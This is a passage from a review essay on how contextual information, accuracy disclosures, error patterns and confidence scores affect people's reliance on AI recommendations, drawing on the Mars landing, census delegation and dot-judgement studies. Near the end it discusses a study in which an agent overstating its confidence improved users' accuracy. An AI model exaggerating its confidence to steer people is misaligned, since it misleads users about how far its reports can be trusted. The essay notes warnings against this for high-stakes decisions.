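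In the first phase, the agent's recommendation was always right. In the second, it was right in 60% of cases and failed in specific weather conditions, which participants were not told about. The experimenters chose 60% because it is below the 70% break-even point from earlier research on automation. The weather errors were meant to mimic an algorithm that works well on familiar data but fails on noisy or unfamiliar data.

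### Results with a perfect agent

Participants made better first decisions when they knew the conditions. Before the recommendation appeared, the decisions of those without contextual information matched it 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for those with the information. The agent was always right, so these figures are also the participants' accuracy. The difference was clear (F(2,82) = 10.425, p = .0001). The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, and the 2 and 82 depend on the number of groups and participants.

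The advantage disappeared once participants saw the agent's recommendation. Final agreement averaged about 90% with or without contextual information (p = .93), because participants without it corrected many of their mistakes by following the agent. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022), which first presented this phase, concludes that final team performance did not improve significantly, although its abstract says that contextual information improved people's overall performance.

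Srivastava and colleagues also concluded in 2022 that contextual information had reduced over-reliance, because participants without it changed their decisions to match the agent's more often (F(2,82) = 18.95, p < .0001). But the agent was never wrong in this phase, so every switch to its answer was a correction rather than over-reliance. Participants with contextual information also had fewer mistakes to correct. Going from 88% to 90% accuracy takes a net change of about one decision in 50, whereas going from 73% to 90% takes about one in six. In the 2023 paper, Srivastava and colleagues accept that agreeing with the agent in this phase may be seen as good behaviour.

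### Results with an agent that is often wrong

Over-reliance became possible in the second phase, when each participant received about four wrong recommendations in ten trials. The table shows the effect of contextual information in both phases, with 2 and 82 degrees of freedom for every test.

| Measure | Agent right 100% of the time | Agent right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the recommendation appeared | F = 10.425, p = .0001 | F = 1.577, p = .21 |
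| Final agreement, all cases | F = 0.076, p = .93 | F = 2.597, p = .08 |
| Final agreement, wrong recommendations only | No wrong recommendations | F = 8.115, p = .0006 |

Contextual information reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Agreement with wrong recommendations fell towards 40% as participants saw and did more with the three screens. Srivastava and colleagues tested many effects, and they examined the wrong recommendations separately after finding no significant effect on agreement overall. However, the p-value of .0006 would remain significant after correction for 50 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

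They also report that agreement with right recommendations rose towards 100%, but give no separate test of this. If it did rise, the lack of a significant effect on overall agreement does not count against contextual information. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) reused data from the earlier experiments and reported that final decisions were correct about 70% of the time without contextual information and about 80% with it. For example, these accuracies would result if people without it accepted 85% of right recommendations and 52.5% of wrong ones, while people with it accepted 93% and 40%. Both groups would then agree with the agent in about 72% of cases.

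The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people made better final decisions with a poor agent when they could see the situation. They did not simply agree with the agent more often, because then they would also have accepted more wrong advice. If the reported rise in agreement with right advice is real, they did not simply become more suspicious either.

### Better decisions or better use of the agent

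A participant who sees a dust storm over the landing site may decide to abort before the agent makes a recommendation. If the agent then recommends landing and she sticks with her decision, this is counted as rejecting wrong advice. The first phase showed that contextual information can improve people's decisions before they see any advice. The second phase found no significant difference in first decisions, but that comparison measured agreement with an agent that was often wrong, so it is weak evidence about how accurate those decisions were.

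The experimenters recorded a first decision in every trial, so they could have calculated how often participants changed it after right advice and after wrong advice. The 2023 paper reports neither rate for the 60% agent, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from participants handling the advice better.

The study also has no group that received contextual information without an agent, which the two-by-two test requires. First decisions in the first phase are a rough substitute, since participants made them before seeing a recommendation. Based on the midpoints of the reported ranges, these decisions were about 73% accurate without contextual information and 88% accurate with it, a gain of 15 points. With the 60% agent, final accuracy was about ten points higher with contextual information, at 80% compared with 70%. By this estimate, contextual information helped no more with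 the poor agent than with no agent.

The same figures suggest that the poor agent lowered its users' scores by two or three points when they couldn't see the conditions, and by seven or eight points when they could. That would make sense, because people who judge well on their own have more correct answers to lose. It would also mean that the best arrangement was to show people the conditions and leave out the agent's recommendation. This calculation is rough because it uses the midpoints of wide ranges, compares two sets of participants and assumes that the scenarios were equally hard in both phases.

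The weather screen makes the result harder to generalise because it displayed the condition in which the agent failed, and that condition probably also directly affected whether the landing was safe. In the parole example, the examiner can infer from missing documents that the agent may be wrong, but not whether to release the prisoner. A commander who sees a dust storm can infer that the agent may be wrong and also that she should probably abort. She can therefore reject the bad recommendation by judging the weather, without learning anything about the agent. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the agent's errors to be detectable by novices.

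Participants with contextual information also received the agent's own judgement of the conditions after making theirs. This judgement was always correct, even in the phase where 40% of the agent's recommendations were wrong. If the agent described the conditions as risky and then recommended landing, a participant could notice the contradiction without remembering anything from the three screens. An experiment that showed the screens without the agent's judgement could separate the value of seeing the situation from the value of a reliable summary of it.

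Another problem with attributing the improvement to shared situation awareness is that Srivastava and colleagues did not measure this awareness the same way in every group, and they say they can't explicitly verify that it increased. They infer the increase from better performance, because successful teams are known to have shared mental models. But people can perform better for other reasons, such as having more relevant information, so this inference assumes what the experiment was meant to test.

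The groups were also small, with 30 people at each level of contextual information and 15 in each of the six groups. The study found no significant interaction between the three screens and the chart-marking exercise (p = .85 for final agreement with the 60% agent), but with so few people, this doesn't establish that the two work independently.

Training may also have made the groups differ. Srivastava and Feigh report in their slides that, to pass the first phase, participants had to answer five of six questions about the conditions correctly and get two of three practice scenarios right. People who never saw the conditions are very unlikely to have been asked the same questions. If the groups with contextual information had to pass an additional test, they may have had more careful participants.

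### Trust and workload

Srivastava and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that contextual information "accurately calibrated the human operator's trust in the recommender". Participants rated the agent's capabilities on a scale from −3 to 3 after the ten trials, and contextual information had no significant effect on the ratings of the 60% agent (p = .48). Those ratings fell somewhat as participants saw more of the conditions, as one would expect if they had noticed the errors, but the trend could easily be chance. Ratings of the perfect agent did not vary with contextual information either, and Srivastava and colleagues write in their discussion that the information did not affect trust.

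A single rating at the end of a short experiment may not be sensitive enough to detect a change in trust. Even a sensitive rating of the agent's general capability would miss trust that varies with the weather. People can also reject more wrong recommendations without thinking less of the agent, if they follow their own judgement whenever conditions look bad. The behavioural result therefore holds regardless of the ratings, but it is evidence about reliance rather than trust.

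Participants reported their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that includes mental demand, effort, frustration and perceived performance. With the perfect agent, those who saw the contextual information reported more effort and less frustration, and rated their own performance higher. With the 60% agent, contextual information increased mental demand (F = 6.54) and, again, effort (F = 3.57). If these tests had the same degrees of freedom as the others, the p-values are about .002 and .03. Frustration and perceived performance did not change significantly. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless say that contextual information raised people's confidence in their own performance in both phases.

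Marking each of the six charts had less effect, and with both agents, participants who did it also tended to report more mental demand and frustration than those who only looked. Marking did not significantly affect final agreement in either phase or agreement with wrong recommendations (p = .12). This is some evidence that knowing the conditions behind a recommendation helps people more than inspecting the recommendation more closely. However, the three screens gave people facts that others lacked, whereas everyone could already see the charts, so marking them added work but no new facts.

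### Context compared with one-sentence explanations

Srivastava and Feigh then asked whether contextual information works as well as an explanation. They analysed data from 180 people who used the 60% agent with neither aid, with contextual information, with an explanation or with both. The explanation was one sentence shown with the recommendation, after the participant's first decision. In one example, the explanation was that the heating looked risky and the acceleration and landing figures looked particularly bad.

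Final decisions were correct about 70% of the time with neither aid and about 80% with one or both. The overall effect was significant (F(3,172) = 8.787, p < .0001). Accuracy with neither aid differed significantly from accuracy in each of the other three conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. According to the paper's table, marking the charts also had a significant effect on accuracy (F(1,172) = 6.199, p = .0137), but the accompanying text states that no other effects were significant.

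Srivastava and Feigh argue that contextual information is nonetheless preferable because explanations made people rely more on the agent. They measured sway, the percentage of decisions that participants changed to match the agent's recommendation, and found it slightly higher with an explanation alone than with contextual information or both aids. Their table mistakenly pairs F(3,172) = 3.469 with a p-value below .0001 for this measure, but an F of that size implies a p-value of about .02. The effect would still be significant at the .05 level, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears. The test also covers all four conditions at once, so it doesn't establish that explanations and contextual information differ.

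A higher sway isn't necessarily a fault either. People who received only an explanation saw it after making their first decisions from the charts, just as people with neither aid did. They presumably made about as many mistakes in those first decisions, yet their final decisions were about ten points more accurate. If so, the explanation improved how they responded to the recommendation. People with contextual information could reach the same final accuracy by making better first decisions and changing fewer of them. The experiment may therefore provide better evidence that explanations help people use the agent than that contextual information does.

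That reading also needs some caution because the explanations were unusually revealing. When the agent was right, the sentence cited two or three charts that supported its recommendation, but when it was wrong, the cited charts were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation. Participants could therefore catch errors by looking at the cited charts, which would not help them if a system gave a convincing reason for a wrong answer.

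The comparison was also not fully randomised. Srivastava and Feigh recruited new people only for the two conditions with explanations, and reused data from their earlier experiments for contextual information alone and for neither aid. Differences between the earlier and new participants could have raised or lowered the apparent benefit of an explanation. For the same reason, the equal accuracy of the three alternatives is weak evidence that they are equivalent. A study of this size could also easily miss a difference of a few points.

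Participants with neither aid took roughly three seconds to complete a trial, according to Srivastava and Feigh, and the aids added to this. Three seconds is very little time to read six charts, make a decision, read a recommendation and decide again. Either the measurement covered only part of the trial or many people in the control group barely looked at the charts. If they barely looked, an aid could have improved accuracy partly by slowing people down. Marking the charts added more time than the aids did, and was the only other factor with a significant effect on accuracy.

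### Whether users learned where the agent fails

Knowing when an agent errs would be more valuable than avoiding a few errors in an experiment, because a user could apply that knowledge to new cases. Srivastava and Feigh say in their abstract that people who saw contextual information were better able to pinpoint the conditions in which the agent erred. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of the two-phase study, makes a similar claim in its abstract, that participants could pinpoint the limits of the agent's capabilities.

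Neither the 2023 account of the two-phase study nor the 2024 comparison describes a measure that would show this. Srivastava and Feigh list final agreement, accuracy, sway, completion time, trust and workload, none of which required participants to name the conditions in which the agent failed or to predict whether its next recommendation would be right. The claim appears to rest on the finding that people with contextual information agreed with fewer wrong recommendations, but they could have done that by judging the weather for themselves.

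Participants also had little opportunity to learn in which weather the agent failed. They received feedback on their decisions in the practice rounds but not in the ten trials that counted. During those trials, they could detect the agent's errors only by trusting their own judgement over its recommendations, and they would have had to notice that these disagreements clustered in certain weather. Some may have noticed. The experimenters could have checked by asking them afterwards when the agent tended to fail, or by showing them new weather conditions and asking whether they expected a correct recommendation.

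### Amount of detail and expert users

A designer must also decide how much of the situation to show. Srivastava and Feigh describe a follow-up experiment with Kolb that presented the Mars conditions at different levels of abstraction, some more detailed than the original screens and some less. They report that performance, shared situation awareness and trust did not drop at any level, and conclude that contextual information helps even when abstract or overwhelmingly detailed.

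Their summary includes no figures, so it is hard to know how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The experiment also tested only how to present facts that the experimenters already knew were relevant. The Mars agent depended on three conditions, one of which marked its errors. A parole file may contain hundreds of facts, and a designer who doesn't know where the agent fails could write a clear summary that doesn't mention that documents are missing. The examiner would then feel well informed but have no reason to doubt the recommendation.

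The Mars participants were novices who worked with the agent for only ten trials. Professionals may gain less from seeing the inputs because they would look for them anyway, or more because they can interpret them better. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied 32 professional pilots making decisions about diverting flights to airports other than the planned destination. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which assists pilots throughout the decision. Continuous support helped pilots reason forward from the situation and think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. In their comments, pilots also favoured designs that help them gather information quickly over designs that recommend an option. This fits the argument that people need to form their own judgement, but faster decisions and broader thinking don't establish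 that the pilots would catch more of an agent's mistakes.

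## Telling users where the agent tends to be right or wrong

Participants in the Mars experiment had to discover for themselves that the agent failed in certain weather. A designer who knows such a pattern can tell users. For example, the designer could add a note beside each recommendation so the parole examiner knows that the agent is right in 95% of cases when the file is complete and in 60% when documents are missing.

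### What the pattern is worth

Suppose the examiner follows the agent on complete files and decides the incomplete ones herself. If she is 75% accurate on both kinds of file, she gets 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% of cases right, compared with 88% if she follows the agent every time. The gain is

*q* × (*h* − *p*)

Here *q* is the share of cases in which the agent tends to err, and *h* and *p* are the user's and the agent's accuracy on those cases only. In the example, this is 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points.

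The formula depends on three conditions. The agent's errors must be regular, because otherwise *p* will be about the same inside the pattern as outside it. The pattern must be simple enough for her to remember and to recognise the cases that fit it. She must also do better than the agent on those cases. This may be the hardest condition to meet, since missing documents probably make a case harder for her too. If she gets only 55% of the incomplete files right, overruling the agent on them lowers her total to 87%.

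She might still benefit from changing the case, for instance by requesting the missing documents. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes people doing something similar in a battle game. The experimenters had made the AI stop attacking in specific situations, such as when there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. A participant who understood this could position her units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. Participants who understood the AI better made better choices about when to use it and worked around its faults while it was running. Skill at the game may explain part of this, if good players were also quicker to understand the AI.

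### Learning the pattern by trial and error

The idea of an error boundary comes from Bansal and colleagues, who tested whether people could learn one from experience. Participants had to decide whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective. They could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for computing the answer. Accepting therefore paid more on average than computing only if Marvin's chance of being right, *p*, was above 80%, the point at which 4 × *p* equals 16 × (1 − *p*).

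The experimenters generated the rule for defects at random and didn't expect anyone to learn it. Participants could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed. The Mars experiment had no comparable test of what people had learned about the agent.

Participants received feedback after every object, and their choices gradually moved closer to the best possible ones. One participant worked with a version of Marvin that failed on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. After another mistake with a red one, she apparently realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

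People scored higher when one combination of two features marked the errors ("red and square") than when two combinations did ("red and square, or small and circle"). Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. These results may overstate how well people learn, because the experimenters excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove careless ones. This probably also removed some people who tried but never found the pattern.

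Trial and error also requires prompt feedback, which many jobs don't provide. A parole examiner may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and she never learns whether a prisoner she kept in custody would have reoffended. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose that developers identify an AI's strengths and weaknesses during testing and share them with users as "behaviour descriptions", which are details of how the AI performs on subgroups of cases.

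### One accuracy figure for every case

Many systems come with only an overall accuracy figure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested how much such a figure helps people detect lies, using 545 participants. They read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. They chose a contestant in each of five transcripts, then saw the AI's choices and could switch to them. The experimenters picked transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five, and told about half the participants how many.

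| AI accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in user's accuracy, hidden | Change in user's accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Disclosure prevented the worst AI from harming its users. Participants expected about 60% accuracy whichever AI they had, so the disclosed figure changed their behaviour only when it was lower than that. The two-point changes in either direction with the 40% AI were not significant.

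Disclosing accuracy did not make people use the best AI more. Participants with that AI were right about 37% of the time on their own and 46% after seeing its advice and its accuracy. They would have scored 60% by always switching to its answer when it disagreed with them. The accuracy figure they saw came from the same transcripts they were judging, which made it more relevant than the test results a real user would get, but they still had to judge when to switch.

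### False alarms and misses

A designer can give slightly more detail by reporting different kinds of error separately. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a university community to find naval mines in sonar images. An automated aid marked suspected mines and was right in 83% of images under both of its settings. The low setting raised false alarms in 12% of images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the high setting raised false alarms in 24% of such images and missed 10% of the mines.

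Half the images contained a mine, so these rates determine how far a user should believe each kind of advice. An alarm was right 87% of the time with the low setting and 79% with the high one. The absence of an alarm was right 80% of the time with the low setting and 88% with the high one. An informed user therefore had some reason to doubt alarms more with the high setting and their absence more with the low one.

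Knocton and colleagues told one group which setting the mine-detection aid was on and its false-alarm rate. These participants trusted the aid more (p = .040), and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same across the two settings. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid was set to do so. But disclosure did not significantly improve people's ability to tell images with mines from images without them. After practice, participants were 84% accurate with no aid, 81% with the aid on its low setting, and 82% with it on its high setting.

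The wording of the disclosure may have limited its value. The script said to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of trials, but these were the rates among images without a mine, so false alarms occurred on only 6% or 12% of all trials. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies disclose how often an alarm is right. This would spare users a calculation that few people would do in their heads, though it wouldn't identify which alarms are false.

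An earlier experiment, *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (2008), tested agents whose failures were systematic. Sixty teams, each with one human operator and two software agents, responded to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios. Knowledge of an agent's reliability significantly affected team performance and how often operators corrected inappropriate recommendations. The paper concludes that even a minimal basis for understanding when to trust the agents helps operators decide when to use them. These results measure reliance and performance, though the paper treats them as evidence about trust. Experienced operators also accepted significantly fewer inappropriate recommendations than inexperienced ones, which fits the condition that users need some ability to do better than the agent.

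### Accuracy by type of case

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether a breakdown of an AI's accuracy helps people choose which cases to delegate to it. They asked 240 people in the United States to judge from census data whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each individual's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours.

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no extra information. Another could open bar charts of the income distribution, which showed, for example, what share of people with a master's degree earned more than $50,000. A third could open charts of how often the AI was right about people with a given attribute, such as a master's degree. The fourth could open both.

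For each of 12 individuals, participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to the case, then decided whether to delegate it to the AI. Afterwards, they classified all 12 themselves, including those they had delegated, and rated how difficult each was. Team accuracy counts the AI's answer for delegated cases and the participant's own answer for the rest. Participants earned a small bonus for each case where their choice led to a correct answer.

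The table compares each group with the one that had no additional information.

| Charts available | Change in team accuracy | Change in cases delegated, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Income distribution | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| AI accuracy by attribute | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

Only the gain of 7.2 points, or nearly one more correct answer in 12, was significant (p = .0026 after correction for multiple comparisons). Participants with both sets of charts also did significantly better than those with either set alone (p = .013 for each comparison). The two smaller gains add up to 4.2 points, so the charts may have helped more together than separately, but Spitzer and colleagues don't report a test of that interaction.

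They also conclude that showing participants the income distribution reduces delegation and that showing them the AI's accuracy increases it. The evidence is mixed. Participants with the accuracy charts delegated 1.8 more cases than those with the income charts (p = .011), but neither group differed significantly from the group with no charts. A regression on individual decisions gives more support. The accuracy charts raised the odds of delegating by about 36% (p = .026), and the income charts lowered them by about 23%, an effect that narrowly missed significance (p = .055). The regression controls for how participants rated themselves, the AI and the difficulty of the case. The charts could change those ratings, so these figures don't capture the charts' full effect on delegation.

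Most of the 7.2-point gain must have come from participants choosing better cases to delegate or classifying the remaining cases more accurately, rather than from delegating more. Participants with both sets of charts delegated 0.68 more cases out of 12, or about 6%. Even if the AI was 30 points more accurate than they were, delegating another 6% at random would have added less than two points.

Spitzer and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that the income charts helped people assess their own ability, that the accuracy charts helped them assess the AI's, and that good delegation requires both. But someone who learns how income varies with education also gets better at guessing incomes. Every participant classified all 12 cases, so the experimenters could have tested whether people's own accuracy differed between the groups. They plot this accuracy but report no such test.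 The income charts alone produced only a small gain, which suggests that better guessing was not the main cause but doesn't rule it out.

No group outperformed the AI working alone. Participants would have done at least as well, on average, by delegating every case.

### What the mediation analysis adds

Spitzer and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to examine why the charts helped. This method estimates how much a treatment changes an intermediate factor, such as a belief, and how strongly that factor predicts the outcome. The product of the two estimates is the indirect effect. The direct effect is the part of the treatment's effect that the intermediate factors don't account for.

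With both sets of charts, participants rated the AI's suitability seven points higher on a 100-point scale, and higher ratings predicted better team accuracy. The indirect effect through these ratings was 0.06 log-odds (95% interval 0.03 to 0.11). Participants also found the cases easier, which contributed another 0.04 (0.02 to 0.08). The direct effect was 0.27, so the measured beliefs account for just over a quarter of the total effect.

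The results for the income charts alone appear to contain a misprint. These charts raised people's ratings of their own ability, and the paper's table gives the resulting indirect effect as 0.06, with an interval from −0.09 to −0.02. The effect must be negative, because higher self-ratings predicted lower team accuracy, but Spitzer and colleagues describe it as part of how the charts improved performance. The corrected sign suggests that the income charts may have done so little on their own partly because they made people confident enough to keep cases that the AI would have got right.

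The analysis can't establish that these beliefs caused the change in accuracy. Random assignment of the charts supports the claim that they changed people's ratings, but the ratings themselves weren't randomly assigned. When an individual's income is easy to guess, participants will tend to give both favourable ratings and correct answers, even if the ratings don't influence the answers. Participants also rated difficulty after making all their delegation decisions, so those ratings can't have caused the decisions.

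### A model trained on another model's mistakes

With charts, users have to combine several accuracy figures for each case themselves. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had a second model do this. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000. The forest was 80% accurate on new cases. They then trained a single decision tree on the same data to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong.

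A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, so it can in principle be used to identify the conditions under which the forest fails. But this tree had 517 nodes, and Behzad and colleagues decided that even the path for a single case would overwhelm users. They showed only the forest's accuracy for the tree's group of similar individuals, such as 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%. Users were therefore warned about some cases without learning the pattern behind the warning.

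The tree was also only 66% accurate at predicting the forest's mistakes. If it is equally accurate on the forest's right and wrong predictions, it will flag about 13 of the 20 errors in 100 cases, along with 27 correct predictions. The forest would then be right in about 67% of flagged cases and 89% of the others. Overruling the forest on flagged cases would help only if the user is right on more than 67% of them.

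The experiment had 272 participants in five groups. They made ten practice decisions and 40 that counted towards a bonus, with feedback after each.

| Help from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

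Participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar individuals did significantly better than those without an AI. They scored 2.5 points higher than those who saw only the prediction, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance in groups of about 50. Their handling of wrong advice did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw confidence scores.

Compared with showing only the prediction, telling people that the AI was 80% accurate raised their odds of agreeing with right advice by about 32% and with wrong advice by about 33%, although only the increase for right advice was significant. People apparently agreed more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Telling them the AI's accuracy for similar individuals more than doubled their odds of agreeing with right advice and did not significantly change agreement with wrong advice overall. This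 suggests that they did get better at telling good advice from bad, but Behzad and colleagues did not record people's answers before they saw the advice, so they could not tell whether people relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

Acceptance of wrong advice did not change overall because two opposite effects roughly offset each other. The experimenters chose the AI's wrong predictions so that half came with a figure below 80% and half with a misleading figure above it. The low figures cut the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 45%, but the misleading ones raised them by about 88%, so people followed the figure whether or not it was a good guide. In ordinary use, the benefit would depend on how often wrong predictions come with low figures, a proportion the experimenters had set at half.

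### Irregular errors and complicated patterns

The tree's modest accuracy may mean that many of the forest's errors followed no simple pattern. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why errors may look irregular to a user. A model that learns general rules will get some exceptions wrong. It may also use information the user can't see, so that two cases that look identical to her differ in the model's input. Finally, the outcome may be partly unpredictable. Whether a prisoner reoffends can depend on whom he happens to meet after his release, and nothing in his file would show that the agent will be wrong about him.

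Charts that cover one attribute at a time can also hide a perfectly regular pattern of errors. Bansal and colleagues imagine a medical model that fails for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. If it is right for everyone else and the four groups are equally large, it will be right for half of the patients in each age group and half of those at each blood pressure level. Every bar in the charts would be at 50%, even though a single sentence could describe exactly when the model fails.

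Showing accuracy for every combination would solve this problem, but there would be far too many combinations to remember. Four attributes with five values each make 625, and most would contain too few past cases for a reliable estimate. Spitzer and colleagues limited their task to four attributes to avoid overloading people. They also caution that their approach may not suit images or text, which lack a short list of attributes to chart.

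A developer could instead choose a model whose errors are easier to describe. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that people may perform better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one that is hard to predict. Evidence on how far to take this trade-off is limited. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared the effects of different error patterns.

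### When an update moves the boundary

An update to the model can mislead even a user who has learned where the agent tends to be right or wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team less accurate if the new version no longer behaves as users expect.

Suppose an update raises the parole agent's overall accuracy from 88% to 90% by making it 90% accurate on both complete and incomplete files. An examiner who still follows it on complete files and decides the incomplete ones herself will now get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 75% = 87% of cases right, down from 91%. She accepts its advice on complete files, where it now makes more mistakes, and overrules it on incomplete files, where it is now more accurate than she is. If the developer tells her about the change, she can follow the agent on every file and get 90% right,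 which is still one point lower than with the old version.

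## Confidence scores and explanations attached to a recommendation

A confidence score or explanation comes with each recommendation, so users don't have to remember where the agent tends to fail. It helps them catch errors only if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong.

### How a confidence score should work

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the agent's record, so that 60% of the recommendations marked 60% are right. In a two-option task, a user can compare such a score with her own chance of being right. Suppose the parole examiner leans towards release and has a probability *h* of being right, and the agent recommends refusal with a score of *s*. One of them must be right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds that the agent is right are

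*s* × (1 − *h*) to (1 − *s*) × *h*

These odds favour the agent when the score *s* is higher than the user's own chance of being right, *h*. She should switch in that case and otherwise keep her answer.

For example, suppose the agent's scores are calibrated, and half of its recommendations have a score of 90% and half a score of 60%. The agent is then right in 75% of cases. The examiner is also 75% accurate, and does equally well on both halves. If she follows the agent when the score is 90% and decides the other cases herself, she gets 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5% of cases right.

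Suppose the agent makes the same recommendations but marks them 95% and 80%. Both scores exceed 75%, so she follows every recommendation and her accuracy falls to 75%. If the scores were 70% and 40%, she would ignore the agent and again get 75%. In either case, she could recover the whole gain by learning how often recommendations with each score are correct, because the higher score still marks the better half. If the agent marked every recommendation 75%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but she could not recover the gain because they would not help her decide which recommendations to reject.

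To apply the rule, the examiner must also know how likely she is to be right on each case. People have some idea of this. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that participants were more accurate when they felt more confident, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals, though this doesn't establish that someone who feels 80% sure is right 80% of the time. People also seem to weigh advice against their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation.

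### Learning to correct a miscalibrated score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn what a misleading confidence score means. Each of their 200 participants watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning how the score related to the AI's accuracy. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback after every judgement.

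| Type of score | Score that best divided right from wrong answers | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low scores meant right answers | 50% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with an equation for how people translate the AI's stated confidence *s* into a perceived chance *v* that it is right:

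log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*s* / (1 − *s*)]

Here *b* is baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly a person responds to differences in the score. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. A person with those values would read a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI is right, and a score of 90% as roughly an 89% chance.

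People can correct for general overconfidence by lowering *b*, but to correct for a reversed score they have to make *w* negative. When the score was reversed, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

These results are encouraging for designers whose systems are merely overconfident. However, the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been 97% accurate, and real scores are seldom that informative. Participants also got immediate feedback, which a parole examiner would not get.

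### Labels that point towards or away from the truth

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied 184 people who had no chance to learn what the scores meant. Participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles.

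Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels (low on a right answer or high on a wrong one), and five had medium labels.

| Measure | Calibrated label | Miscalibrated label |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Odds of giving up a right answer after wrong advice, divided by odds of keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
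| Odds of keeping a wrong answer after right advice, divided by odds of correcting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in users' accuracy was 18 to 23 points with calibrated labels and 0 to 4 points with miscalibrated ones. No group received the advice without labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the roughly 20-point gain came from adding calibrated labels.

The experimenters also chose the labels knowing which answers were right, which no real agent can do. Among recommendations with a calibrated score of 90%, one in ten is still wrong, and the experimenters would have counted each of those as miscalibrated. Every participant saw eight labels that pointed towards the right answer and seven that pointed away from it, so the labels as a whole were almost worthless. The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels anyway, and do well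 or badly depending on whether the labels point towards the right answer.

Some of the 18-point difference may also come from the puzzles, which differed between the two sets. Only correct advice can fix a mistake, so the gain depends on how much correct advice each set contained. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty and the fixed order may have affected the results.

Participants probably rejected too much of the low-confidence advice. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of the puzzles on their own. If "slightly confident" meant a 40% chance of being right, participants should usually have followed the advice, but the label didn't include a number they could compare with their own chances.

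An agent that exaggerates its confidence could help people who tend to reject good advice. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy. Exaggeration can work when the agent is more accurate than its users, but it would also make them accept more wrong advice, and Fregosi and colleagues warn against it for high-stakes decisions.

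### Scores that people follow without becoming more accurate

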